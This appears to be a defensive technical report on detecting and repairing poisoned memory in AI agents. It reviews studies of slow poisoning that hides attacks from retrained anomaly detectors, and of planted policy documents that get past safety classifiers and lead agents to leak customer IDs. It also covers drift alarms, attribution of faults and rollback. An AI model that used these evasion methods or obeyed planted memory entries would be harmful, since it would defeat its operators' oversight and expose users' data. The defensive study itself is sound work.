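Kravchik and Shabtai (2020) initially found slow poisoning much harder in *Can't Boil This Frog*, which used recordings from a small water-treatment plant in Singapore. Their detector was an autoencoder, a neural network trained to compress its input and reconstruct it. A large reconstruction error suggests that the readings do not fit the plant's normal behaviour. The detector was regularly retrained on readings that had raised no alarm. The attacker knew everything about the detector and could falsify one sensor, for example to report a low water level while the tank overflowed.

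Kravchik and Shabtai tried to hide ten of the recorded attacks from the detector. They couldn't hide any at full strength, and could hide only four after weakening them. Adding two related sensors let the detector catch three of those four. The fourth had been too subtle for the alarm limit from the start, and the detector caught it when the limit was halved. They attribute the detector's resistance to the physical links between readings. Water flowing into a tank has to raise its level, so a false level reading contradicts the flow meter.

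The follow-up study, *Practical Evaluation of Poisoning Attacks on Online Anomaly Detectors* (Kravchik, Demetrio and colleagues, 2022), was far less reassuring. It simulated seven attacks on the same plant by altering recordings of normal operation. When the detector examined two readings at a time, one poisoning method hid all seven attacks, and six of them needed at most three poisoned sequences. For three of the seven, the detector used the same four signals that had blocked poisoning in the earlier study. In tests on artificial signals, an attacker with unlimited time could get the detector to accept almost any target. The researchers add that a human operator would be more likely to notice a long attack, and that ordinary changes in the plant could undo its effect.

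Two changes made poisoning harder, and both should help with value scores. When the detector examined 30 readings at a time, one attack failed and the others needed between 5 and 39 poisoned sequences. A lower alarm limit also made several attacks fail, and lowering the limit from 0.2 to 0.05 would not have caused false alarms on the plant's data. These results support judging conduct over many turns and measuring ordinary variation before choosing a limit.

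No physical law links candour with kindness, so an attacker can lower one without contradicting the other. An operator can add a weaker cross-check by comparing scores with countable events. If the caution score stays high while the agent confirms fewer changed account numbers by phone, either the agent or the scorer has changed.

Another result from the follow-up supports using a second scorer. Poison designed for the autoencoder did not hide any attack from a differently built network in 70 tested combinations of settings, but it did weaken that network's response. Two scorers built on similar models may therefore share more of the error.

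### Gradual drift in simulated robots

Hong (2026), in *The Boiling Frog Threshold*, tested whether an agent can detect gradually growing errors in its sensor readings. The agents were four simulated robots that had learned to move. Hong trained a separate program for each robot to predict its next sensor readings, and treated large prediction errors as a sign of a problem. In each 1,000-step episode, the readings were accurate for the first 300 steps, then a small error grew by a fixed amount at every step.

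Hong compared three families of detector. The first used a moving average of the prediction error, the second used the error's variance, and the third checked whether individual errors were unusually large. All three compared the errors with a record from before the drift. Each detected almost nothing below a certain rate of drift and nearly every case slightly above it. That threshold ranged from about 0.0001 per step in one robot to 0.012 in another, and the accuracy of the prediction program did not predict it.

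This boundary differs from the speed limit of an alarm on a moving baseline, because Hong's detectors had a fixed reference. The drift had only 700 steps to grow, so the detectors would probably catch slower drift in longer episodes. The numbers depend on how each robot moves, so anyone monitoring value scores should measure the boundary for those scores by adding artificial declines to real ones and recording which declines the alarm detects.

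No detector flagged oscillating drift, even at the highest setting. Hong attributes this to the positive and negative errors cancelling out, and concludes that no detector based on prediction error could find such drift. But the comparison with steady drift is uneven, because at the same setting the steady error grew to 700 times the initial step by the end of an episode, while the oscillating error never exceeded one step.

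Whether a CUSUM on value scores detects back-and-forth drift depends on how long each swing lasts. If an agent scores 0.2 too low on one turn and 0.2 too high on the next, its average stays the same and a CUSUM with a slack of 0.05 returns to zero every second turn. If it scores 0.2 too low for four turns in a row, the sum reaches 0.6 and exceeds a limit of 0.5. An operator can catch the rapid swings by also tracking the variance of the scores.

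Moderate drift made Hopper, a one-legged robot, fall before any alarm went off. At one setting, it fell an average of 25 steps after the drift began, while the detectors needed about 50 steps of evidence. Hopper is unusually fragile and falls in about half of episodes even with almost no drift, but any agent that can do irreversible harm has the same timing problem. A cumulative alarm that needs ten turns of evidence cannot stop a fraudulent payment on the third turn, so actions that could do such harm need a separate check before the agent carries them out.

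Hong also tried CUSUM and got false alarms in over 95% of cases without drift. Hong's explanation is that the test assumes a stable level of variation, but the prediction errors rose and fell even in normal operation. The length of the episodes may also explain part of the result, because with the settings in JMP's table, even stable data would produce at least one false alarm in about 78% of 700-step periods.

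Value scores could cause the same problem, since a run of difficult conversations lowers them even if the agent has not changed. An operator can reduce this by keeping a separate anchor for each kind of task, or by running the alarm on a fixed set of test tasks. The second method also works for an agent whose value memory is a text file, because the alarm needs only scores of the agent's conduct, not a numeric memory.

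### Choosing the settings

The operator first decides how many false alarms to tolerate. SAS, another maker of statistics software, describes choosing k and h together so that the average time to an alarm is long when nothing has changed and short after a change of a given size.

The slack, k, should be half the size of the change the operator most wants to detect (Bourazas 2026, *Statistical Process Control*). The common default of 0.5σ therefore suits a change of 1σ. A smaller slack detects small changes sooner and large ones later.

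The limit h then follows from the false-alarm rate. For a test that looks only for decline, with k = 0.5σ, an approximation by the statistician David Siegmund gives the average number of turns between false alarms as

2(eᵇ − b − 1), where b = h/σ + 1.166

The average delay is about 2(b − 1) turns after a lasting fall of 1σ and about b² turns after one of 0.5σ. These formulas agree closely with JMP's table. The last column below gives the delay for a threshold alarm with the same false-alarm rate.

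| Turns between false alarms | Limit h | CUSUM delay, fall of 1σ | CUSUM delay, fall of 0.5σ | Threshold delay, fall of 1σ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 940 | 5σ | 10 | 38 | 52 |
| 3,000 | 6.15σ | 13 | 54 | 123 |
| 15,000 | 7.76σ | 16 | 80 | 416 |

Reducing false alarms by a factor of 16 adds only about six turns to the time it takes to detect a 1σ fall. With a threshold alarm, the same reduction makes detection take eight times as long.

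Suppose an assistant with five values handles 100 turns a day, and its operator accepts one false alarm a month. That is one in 3,000 turns across all five values, so each value may cause one in 15,000. If σ is 0.1, the slack is 0.05 and the limit is 0.78. A lasting fall of 0.1 in any value then triggers an alarm after about 16 turns, and a fall of 0.05 after about 80, which is less than a day. If the smaller fall matters more, the operator can lower the slack to 0.025 and raise the limit to 1.39. This shortens the delay to about 52 turns for a fall of 0.05 but lengthens it to about 19 for a fall of 0.1.

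These figures hold only if the anchor is accurate. An anchor averaged over 100 trial turns is typically off by 0.1σ. If it is too high by that amount, false alarms come every 3,900 turns instead of every 15,000. With 2,500 trial turns, the typical error is 0.02σ, and an anchor too high by that amount gives a false alarm about every 11,400 turns.

The formulas also assume that scores are independent and follow a bell curve. Value scores often break both assumptions, because most are close to the top of the scale and turns in the same conversation resemble one another. The operator can average each conversation into one observation, then check the limit by running the alarm on thousands of sequences of conversations drawn at random from the supervised trial. If the alarm fires too often, the operator should raise h. After that, σ, k and h, like the anchor, should change only with approval.

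Observations accumulate slowly for a value that rarely comes up. If the assistant has to confirm a changed account number twice a month, collecting 16 observations takes eight months. The operator can instead give the agent 20 staged requests a week, with storage switched off, and run the alarm on those results.

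## Telling a poisoned memory from a faulty model, and repairing it

An alarm shows that an agent's behavior has changed, but not why. The fault may lie in the memory or in the model, for instance after the provider updates the model. The operator has to find out which, because retraining or replacing the model leaves a poisoned memory in place, and restoring the memory won't fix a faulty model.

### How a planted policy loses its origin

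Ahad, Hossain and colleagues (2026) use the term Misattribution Gap for the mistake of blaming the model for an attack on its memory. In their opening example, three agents write reports for a company's board, and the reports start including customers' ID numbers, which company policy forbids. The company retrains the model and the violation stops, but it returns in the next reporting cycle. The agents are following a document that someone uploaded to their shared memory three months earlier.

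The document reads like an ordinary compliance policy. Ahad and colleagues call the attack Semantic Norm Drift, because it changes what the agents treat as the rule. It has four steps:

1. The attacker uploads the document, and the safety classifiers let it through.
2. The software stores it beside the company's genuine policies without recording where it came from.
3. In later sessions, the agents search for relevant policies and retrieve it.
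4. The agents obey it, and the software saves their reports in the same memory, which can reinforce the planted rule.

A value memory can lose the origin of an outsider's claim in the same way when the agent summarises it.

Ahad and colleagues tested 70 planted documents, 50 about finance and 20 about health records, among 90 genuine ones. Five had no effect, because the model revealed the forbidden identifiers even without them. For 59 of the other 65, the agent's written reasoning cited the planted document as its authority. In a longer test with 14 of the most effective documents and four models, 64% of the document-model pairs reached the maximum violation rate within five sessions.

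The detailed results are weaker than the abstract, which reports that the attribution system attributed all 64 documented failures to the model and that four safety classifiers detected nothing at 510 checkpoints. Of three attribution methods, one attributed all 64 failures to the model, another attributed half to the model and half to the memory, and the third returned "memory_ambiguous" every time. Two classifiers detected nothing at 508 checkpoints, but the other two flagged 20% and 30% of the final reports, so an operator running all four would have had some warning.

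The amount of harm is also uncertain. A text search found the forbidden identifier in 19% of outputs, while a judge model found it in 88%. Ahad and colleagues attribute the gap to outputs that convey the identifier in other words, so the higher figure depends on the judge's accuracy.

### What the indistinguishability theorem proves

The paper's main theorem is that any series of session logs from a poisoned system could also have come from a misaligned model with a clean memory. The proof replaces the planted document with harmless filler that the agents retrieve just as often, then changes the model so that it commits the violation by itself at the same rate. According to the paper, someone who sees only the logs therefore cannot tell the two systems apart.

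This requires the logs to look the same with the filler as with the planted document. But the logs in the proof include the retrieved text, and a policy about adding customer numbers does not look like filler. The two logs look the same only to an auditor who ignores the retrieved documents or accepts the planted one as genuine. The agents' written reasoning, which the proof leaves out, would also usually point to the document.

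Ahad and colleagues extend the conclusion to red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system misbehave, but the proof doesn't support this. If testers ran the model with an empty memory, only a misaligned model would still commit the violation.

A narrower version of the theorem, that an agent's behavior alone doesn't reveal its cause, is sound. This limit matters more for a numeric value memory than for a document store, because the numeric memory has no text to read. A caution score of 0.3 looks the same whether an attacker or a faulty model lowered it.

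Rerunning the agent gets around the theorem because it changes the system instead of only observing it. An operator can give the same tasks to three combinations of model and memory:

| Combination | If the memory is at fault | If the model is at fault |
|---|---|---|
| Current model, current memory | Fault appears | Fault appears |
| Current model, earlier approved memory | Fault disappears | Fault appears |
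| Earlier model, current memory | Fault appears | Fault disappears |

If the fault appears in all three, both the memory and the model may need repair, since a faulty model can write bad entries that outlast it. If it appears only in the first, the current model probably mishandles an entry that did not affect the earlier model.

### Finding the entry responsible

Ahad and colleagues look for the cause of a violation with Counterfactual Composition Testing, which first reruns the agents three times to confirm that the violation recurs. It then removes stored entries one at a time, starting with those the agents retrieve most often, and reruns the agents three times after each removal. The method identifies the cause as the first entry whose removal stops the violation in most runs.

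The method found the planted document in 21 of the 24 attack scenarios in which the violation recurred (87.5%), and it raised no false alarms in 14 harmless ones. In the three misses, the model kept adding patient identifiers after the removal because the stored outputs of earlier sessions were full of clinical vocabulary. These figures come from the sixth and final version of the experiment, after Ahad and colleagues had changed the number of reruns and replaced one document. The final version found 84% of all 25 attacks, while earlier versions found 76–84%, and some of those had a false-alarm rate of 7%. Fourteen harmless scenarios are also too few to establish a low false-alarm rate, since a true rate of nearly 20% could still produce no false alarms.

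Removing entries one at a time and retesting could take 303 runs for a memory with 100 entries. This method also fails if two planted entries can each cause the violation, because removing either one leaves the other. Testing dated copies of the whole memory makes more sense for a gradual shift. With 30 daily copies, an operator can test the middle one, discard the half that cannot contain the change, and repeat, finding the first bad day in five tests. This works if conduct was good before that day and bad from then on.

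A second defence, Memory-Persistent Information-Flow Control, acts before any harm occurs. It labels outside documents when it stores them, and when an agent retrieves a labelled document, it deletes phrases about including particular data fields. This blocked 107 of 110 attacks (97.3%), while an earlier method whose labels vanish at the end of a session blocked nine. Results were less favourable in a separate breakdown of 55 cases, where the defence blocked all 24 finance attacks and 13 of 15 health-record attacks on two models, but only one of 16 health-record attacks on two others. The phrase filter would miss a value statement such as "I trust long-standing customers" because it doesn't mention a data field. The label would still be useful if it survives summarising.

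The paper's third defence flags documents that agents retrieve for very different queries. It separated 18 planted documents from eight genuine ones, but Ahad and colleagues set its threshold using those same documents. The defence would not help with a value memory that loads in every session, because the agent retrieves every line equally often.

*MemAudit* (2026) combines removal tests with a search for entries that fit poorly with the rest of the memory, then ranks the suspicious entries. Removing these entries substantially reduced attacks in question answering and in a longer interactive task. However, a series of small, consistent changes to a value memory might not contain an entry that stands out.

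### Predicting which memory would change the agent's behaviour

Rerunning a task for every retrieved entry is too slow while a user is waiting. *DriftGuard* describes a program that learns from reruns done in advance. For each retrieved memory, a language model writes a neutral version without the suspected harmful directions. The researchers then continued the task from the same point with each version, repeated the comparison three times, and took the majority result on four questions:

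- Did the agent's next action change?
- Did a successful attack fail?
- Did a policy violation disappear?
- Did a failed task succeed?

A small language model learned to predict these results from information available before the action. In use, it estimates four probabilities for each memory and takes the highest as the memory's risk score. If the score reaches the cut-off, another model rewrites the memory before the agent sees it.

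The researchers chose the cut-off on separate validation data by maximising F1, a measure that rewards finding harmful memories and penalises flagging harmless ones, and then kept it fixed. The cut-offs for the three benchmarks were 0.033, 0.081 and 0.093, so a designer should recalibrate the cut-off for each agent instead of copying a published number.

The next table shows the share of harmful memories found when the cut-off wrongly flags 10% of harmless ones. The agent used GPT-5.6 Luna.

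| Benchmark | DriftGuard | Claude Opus 5, given examples |
|---|---|---|
| MINJA | 66.8% | 53.2% |
| AgentPoison | 72.6% | 56.2% |
| MPBench | 55.2% | 39.8% |

DriftGuard is clearly better than asking a strong model, but most of its warnings can still be wrong. On MPBench, about 41 of every 1,000 retrieved memories were harmful. At this setting, DriftGuard would flag 23 of them along with 96 harmless ones, so only about one warning in five would be right. That is accurate enough to justify temporarily rewriting a flagged memory, but not permanently deleting it.

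The effect on tasks was large. These are the results on Mem2ActBench, one of three benchmarks in the defence tests:

| Attack | Attack success: before → after | Task success: before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Open instruction to the agent | 46.7% → 5.3% | 47.7% → 77.3% |
| False record of past success | 48.3% → 4.2% | 38.3% → 75.1% |
| Dormant entry that a later topic activates | 77.4% → 3.3% | 11.5% → 56.1% |

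With DriftGuard, attacks still succeeded 3.3–6.2% of the time across the three benchmarks, compared with 7.0–13.7% for A-MemGuard, the next best defence. DriftGuard added about 1.5 seconds per task, mostly for rewriting memories. Rewriting alone does not explain the benefit, because task success collapsed when the cut-off was so low that DriftGuard rewrote nearly every memory.

Removing entries one by one can miss a gradual shift spread over many entries. DriftGuard can miss it too, because its training changes only one memory at a time. It also rewrites only what the agent sees, so the operator still has to repair the stored memory.

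### Repairing the memory in order

Once a diagnosis points to the memory, the operator can repair it in five steps:

1. Stop all updates, including the agent's own summaries, and save a copy of the damaged memory as evidence. File or database permissions should enforce the stop, since an instruction to wait for approval still let OpenClaw accept 5% of planted entries.
2. Restore a dated snapshot from before the damage, along with the weights, retention factor and scoring prompt in use at the time.
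3. Keep everything recorded since then out of the agent's reach, and replay it through a check one entry at a time.
4. Recompute the average from the snapshot, using only the scores that pass.
5. Test the agent on staged tasks, including the request that exposed the fault, before allowing updates again.

Nobody has tested this whole sequence on a numeric value memory, though there is evidence for some of the steps.

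Restoring the memory does not undo payments the agent has made or emails it has sent, so the operator also has to review everything the agent has done since the poisoning began and reverse the harmful actions where possible.

### Restoring a snapshot or waiting for honest turns

Suppose the memory for caution is 0.80 and β is 0.9. A planted instruction then lowers every caution score to 0.30, and an alarm that runs on scheduled tests fires 40 turns later. The share of the clean memory that remains is

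0.9⁴⁰ ≈ 0.015

Ordinary averaging has thus replaced more than 98% of the clean memory, which now stands at

0.015 × 0.80 + 0.985 × 0.30 ≈ 0.31

After removing the instruction, the operator can either restore the snapshot, which returns the memory to 0.80 at once, or wait for honest turns to raise it. In the linear model used earlier for attacks, waiting takes longer when the feedback strength ρ is higher, because each honest turn closes a fraction (1 − β)(1 − ρ) of the remaining gap.

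| Feedback strength ρ | First honest score without a restore | Turns until the memory is within 0.05 of 0.80 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 22 |
| 0.5 | 0.55 | 45 |
| 0.9 | 0.36 | 228 |
| 0.99 | 0.31 | 2,287 |
| 1 | 0.31 | Never |

If the agent ignores its memory, waiting is nearly as good as restoring, because the agent behaves well as soon as the instruction is gone and its memory recovers within 22 turns. At ρ = 0.9, the agent keeps behaving badly after the attack ends because it follows the standard the attack left in memory, and recovery takes more than two days at 100 turns a day. At ρ = 1, the memory stays at 0.31 until someone restores it. An operator who has not measured ρ should therefore restore the snapshot.

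A slower memory is damaged less but takes longer to recover. At β = 0.99, 67% of the clean memory remains after the same 40 turns, and the stored value falls only from 0.80 to 0.63. Returning to within 0.05 of 0.80 then takes 120 turns at ρ = 0 and about 1,200 at ρ = 0.9.

Feedback also complicates the replay. Suppose the operator restores 0.80 and replays five turns from just after the instruction was removed, when feedback at ρ = 0.9 kept the scores at about 0.36. Those turns would pass a check on their source because they are genuine and involve no attacker, but averaging them in would lower the restored memory to 0.62. If ρ is high, the operator should either rerun those tasks with the restored memory and use the new scores, or discard the turns.

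### What tests of rollback found

Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested a similar procedure on text memories in *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions*. Their program traces which claims, actions and later entries relied on a faulty memory, and keeps those that have independent support. It then repeats the affected steps needed for a correct answer. The test used 150 constructed cases in shopping, travel and customer support, with poisoned, outdated, misattributed or badly summarised entries.

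| Method | Corrected the answer | Failure returned afterwards | Good memories kept | Average model calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear the whole memory | 40.7% | 19.7% | 0% | 4.0 |
| Delete every retrieved entry | 34.0% | 43.1% | 78.9% | 4.1 |
| Let a language model plan the repair | 77.3% | 12.1% | 100% | 9.8 |
| Trace and repeat the affected steps | 85.3% | 26.6% | 100% | 5.7 |
| Trace, then repeat nearly all steps | 84.0% | 7.1% | 100% | 24.0 |

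The third column covers only cases in which the method had corrected the answer. Clearing the memory did poorly because it also deleted good entries that many tasks depended on. Repeating nearly all steps took about four times as many model calls as repeating the affected ones, but the failure returned far less often. The extra calls are probably worthwhile for a value memory, because it influences every later session.

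Wang and colleagues obtained these results under favourable conditions. They told the program which memories were faulty and gave it full records of what the agent had read and written. The results also show little about quarantine, because the program quarantined none of the 143 entries that might have inherited a fault. It found independent support for 141 of them, but its check accepts an entry with a single sound source, even if that source supports only part of the entry.

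Quarantine has to remove entries from retrieval, because labeling them may have no effect. Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *Revoked but Still Authoritative*, gave five memory systems an old policy and its replacement. Some systems kept the old policy and marked it as invalid, but stored the mark separately from the text the agent received. Two systems returned both policies, one of them only with a non-default setting. Both systems ranked the old policy above the new one in every scenario, and agents then chose the unsafe action in more than 40% of trials.

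Asking the agent to clean its own memory is unreliable too. In *MemSecBench*, Chen, Xie and colleagues (2026) gave poisoned agents a neutral clean-up request that did not name the bad entry. On average, the agents removed the poison in 86.3% of cases but kept all the required good memories in only 62.5%, and did both in 56.1%. The rate for doing both ranged from 21% to 93% across 24 combinations of agent, memory system and model. With GPT-5.5 and each agent's own memory files, it was 87.5% for OpenClaw and 51.2% for Hermes. MemEvoBench's correction tool, which lets a model rewrite misleading entries, even made one model's results worse. An agent can suggest repairs, but a person or a separate program should compare them with the snapshot.

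### The SSGM framework

The permanent log that *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* proposes for correcting summaries is part of a larger design, Stability and Safety Governed Memory (SSGM), which would prepare an agent for this kind of repair. New entries can go into the log, but nobody can change old ones. The agent works with a separate, editable memory, which the software can roll back after serious damage.

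Before saving an update, the software compares it with a set of protected facts and rejects it if it contradicts any of them. Suppose one protected fact is that the agent confirms changed account numbers by phone. The check should reject "I pay long-standing suppliers without checks". But it would accept "I pay invoices promptly", the last step in the earlier summarising example, because leaving out a rule does not contradict it. It also would not stop a numeric memory from falling from 0.80 to 0.79.

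SSGM also checks entries when the agent retrieves them. It requires proof that an entry came from a trusted source, checks whether the user may see it, and gives it a weight that falls with age:

w = exp(−(t/η)^κ)

Here t is the time since the agent last successfully retrieved the entry, η sets how fast the weight falls, and κ sets the shape of the curve. The software archives entries whose weight drops below a limit. With η = 30 days, κ = 1 and a limit of 0.1, an unused entry lasts 69 days.

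SSGM's decay rule suits an old delivery address but not a value. A value that applies in rare emergencies and last came up three months ago has a weight of 0.05, so the software would archive it. A planted line that the agent retrieves every day keeps a weight of about 0.97. A designer who adopts SSGM should exempt values from decay.

SSGM is a proposal, and its paper reports no experiments. The paper makes three predictions for others to test: that the checks and corrections limit drift, that access rules reduce leaks between users, and that checking for contradictions slows down saving memories. Its mathematical limit on drift assumes that each correction brings the memory close to the truth, which is difficult to do.

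Other researchers have tested some of these ideas separately. Source labels reduced attacks in experiments by Motwani and by Ahad and colleagues, and results from Wang and colleagues support tracing and replay. *Forgetting is Not Always Bad* (2026) tested a different kind of decay. Weak probes expose suspicious entries, and these fade while good ones grow stronger. The paper reports good protection with little overhead. But an entry can still influence the agent while it fades, so immediate quarantine is safer for a value memory.

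### Choosing how far back to go

An older snapshot is more likely to be clean, but restoring it discards more learning and leaves more to review. If checking a turn takes one minute, reviewing 40 turns takes 40 minutes, and reviewing a month at 100 turns a day takes 50 hours. The agent cannot learn during the review, so a user who changes their preferences has to repeat them. The operator can shorten the review by replaying direct requests from known users and leaving outside documents until later.

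The snapshot may also contain the poison. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) points out that an entry can return to the context window weeks after the agent stored it. In the earlier refund example, six weeks passed between the planted instruction and the fraud. Every copy from the previous month would have contained the instruction, and ordinary tests might not have activated it. Each candidate snapshot therefore needs to be tested with the request that caused the harm.

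A gradual shift makes the starting date harder to find. The operator can estimate it from when a cumulative alarm was last at zero, but this can be too late because the alarm doesn't count shortfalls smaller than its slack. If scores fall by 0.0003 per turn and the slack is 0.05, the sum stays at zero for the first 166 turns, by which time scores have fallen by almost 0.05. The operator should therefore choose a snapshot from well before the estimated start and compare it with the fixed anchor.

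Keeping daily copies of the memory for a month and monthly copies for a year would cover quick and slow attacks and use little storage. The operator should keep the original approved version indefinitely and store every copy where the agent's tools cannot change it. If no later copy passes the tests, the original is the safest starting point, although the agent then has to relearn everything its users taught it.
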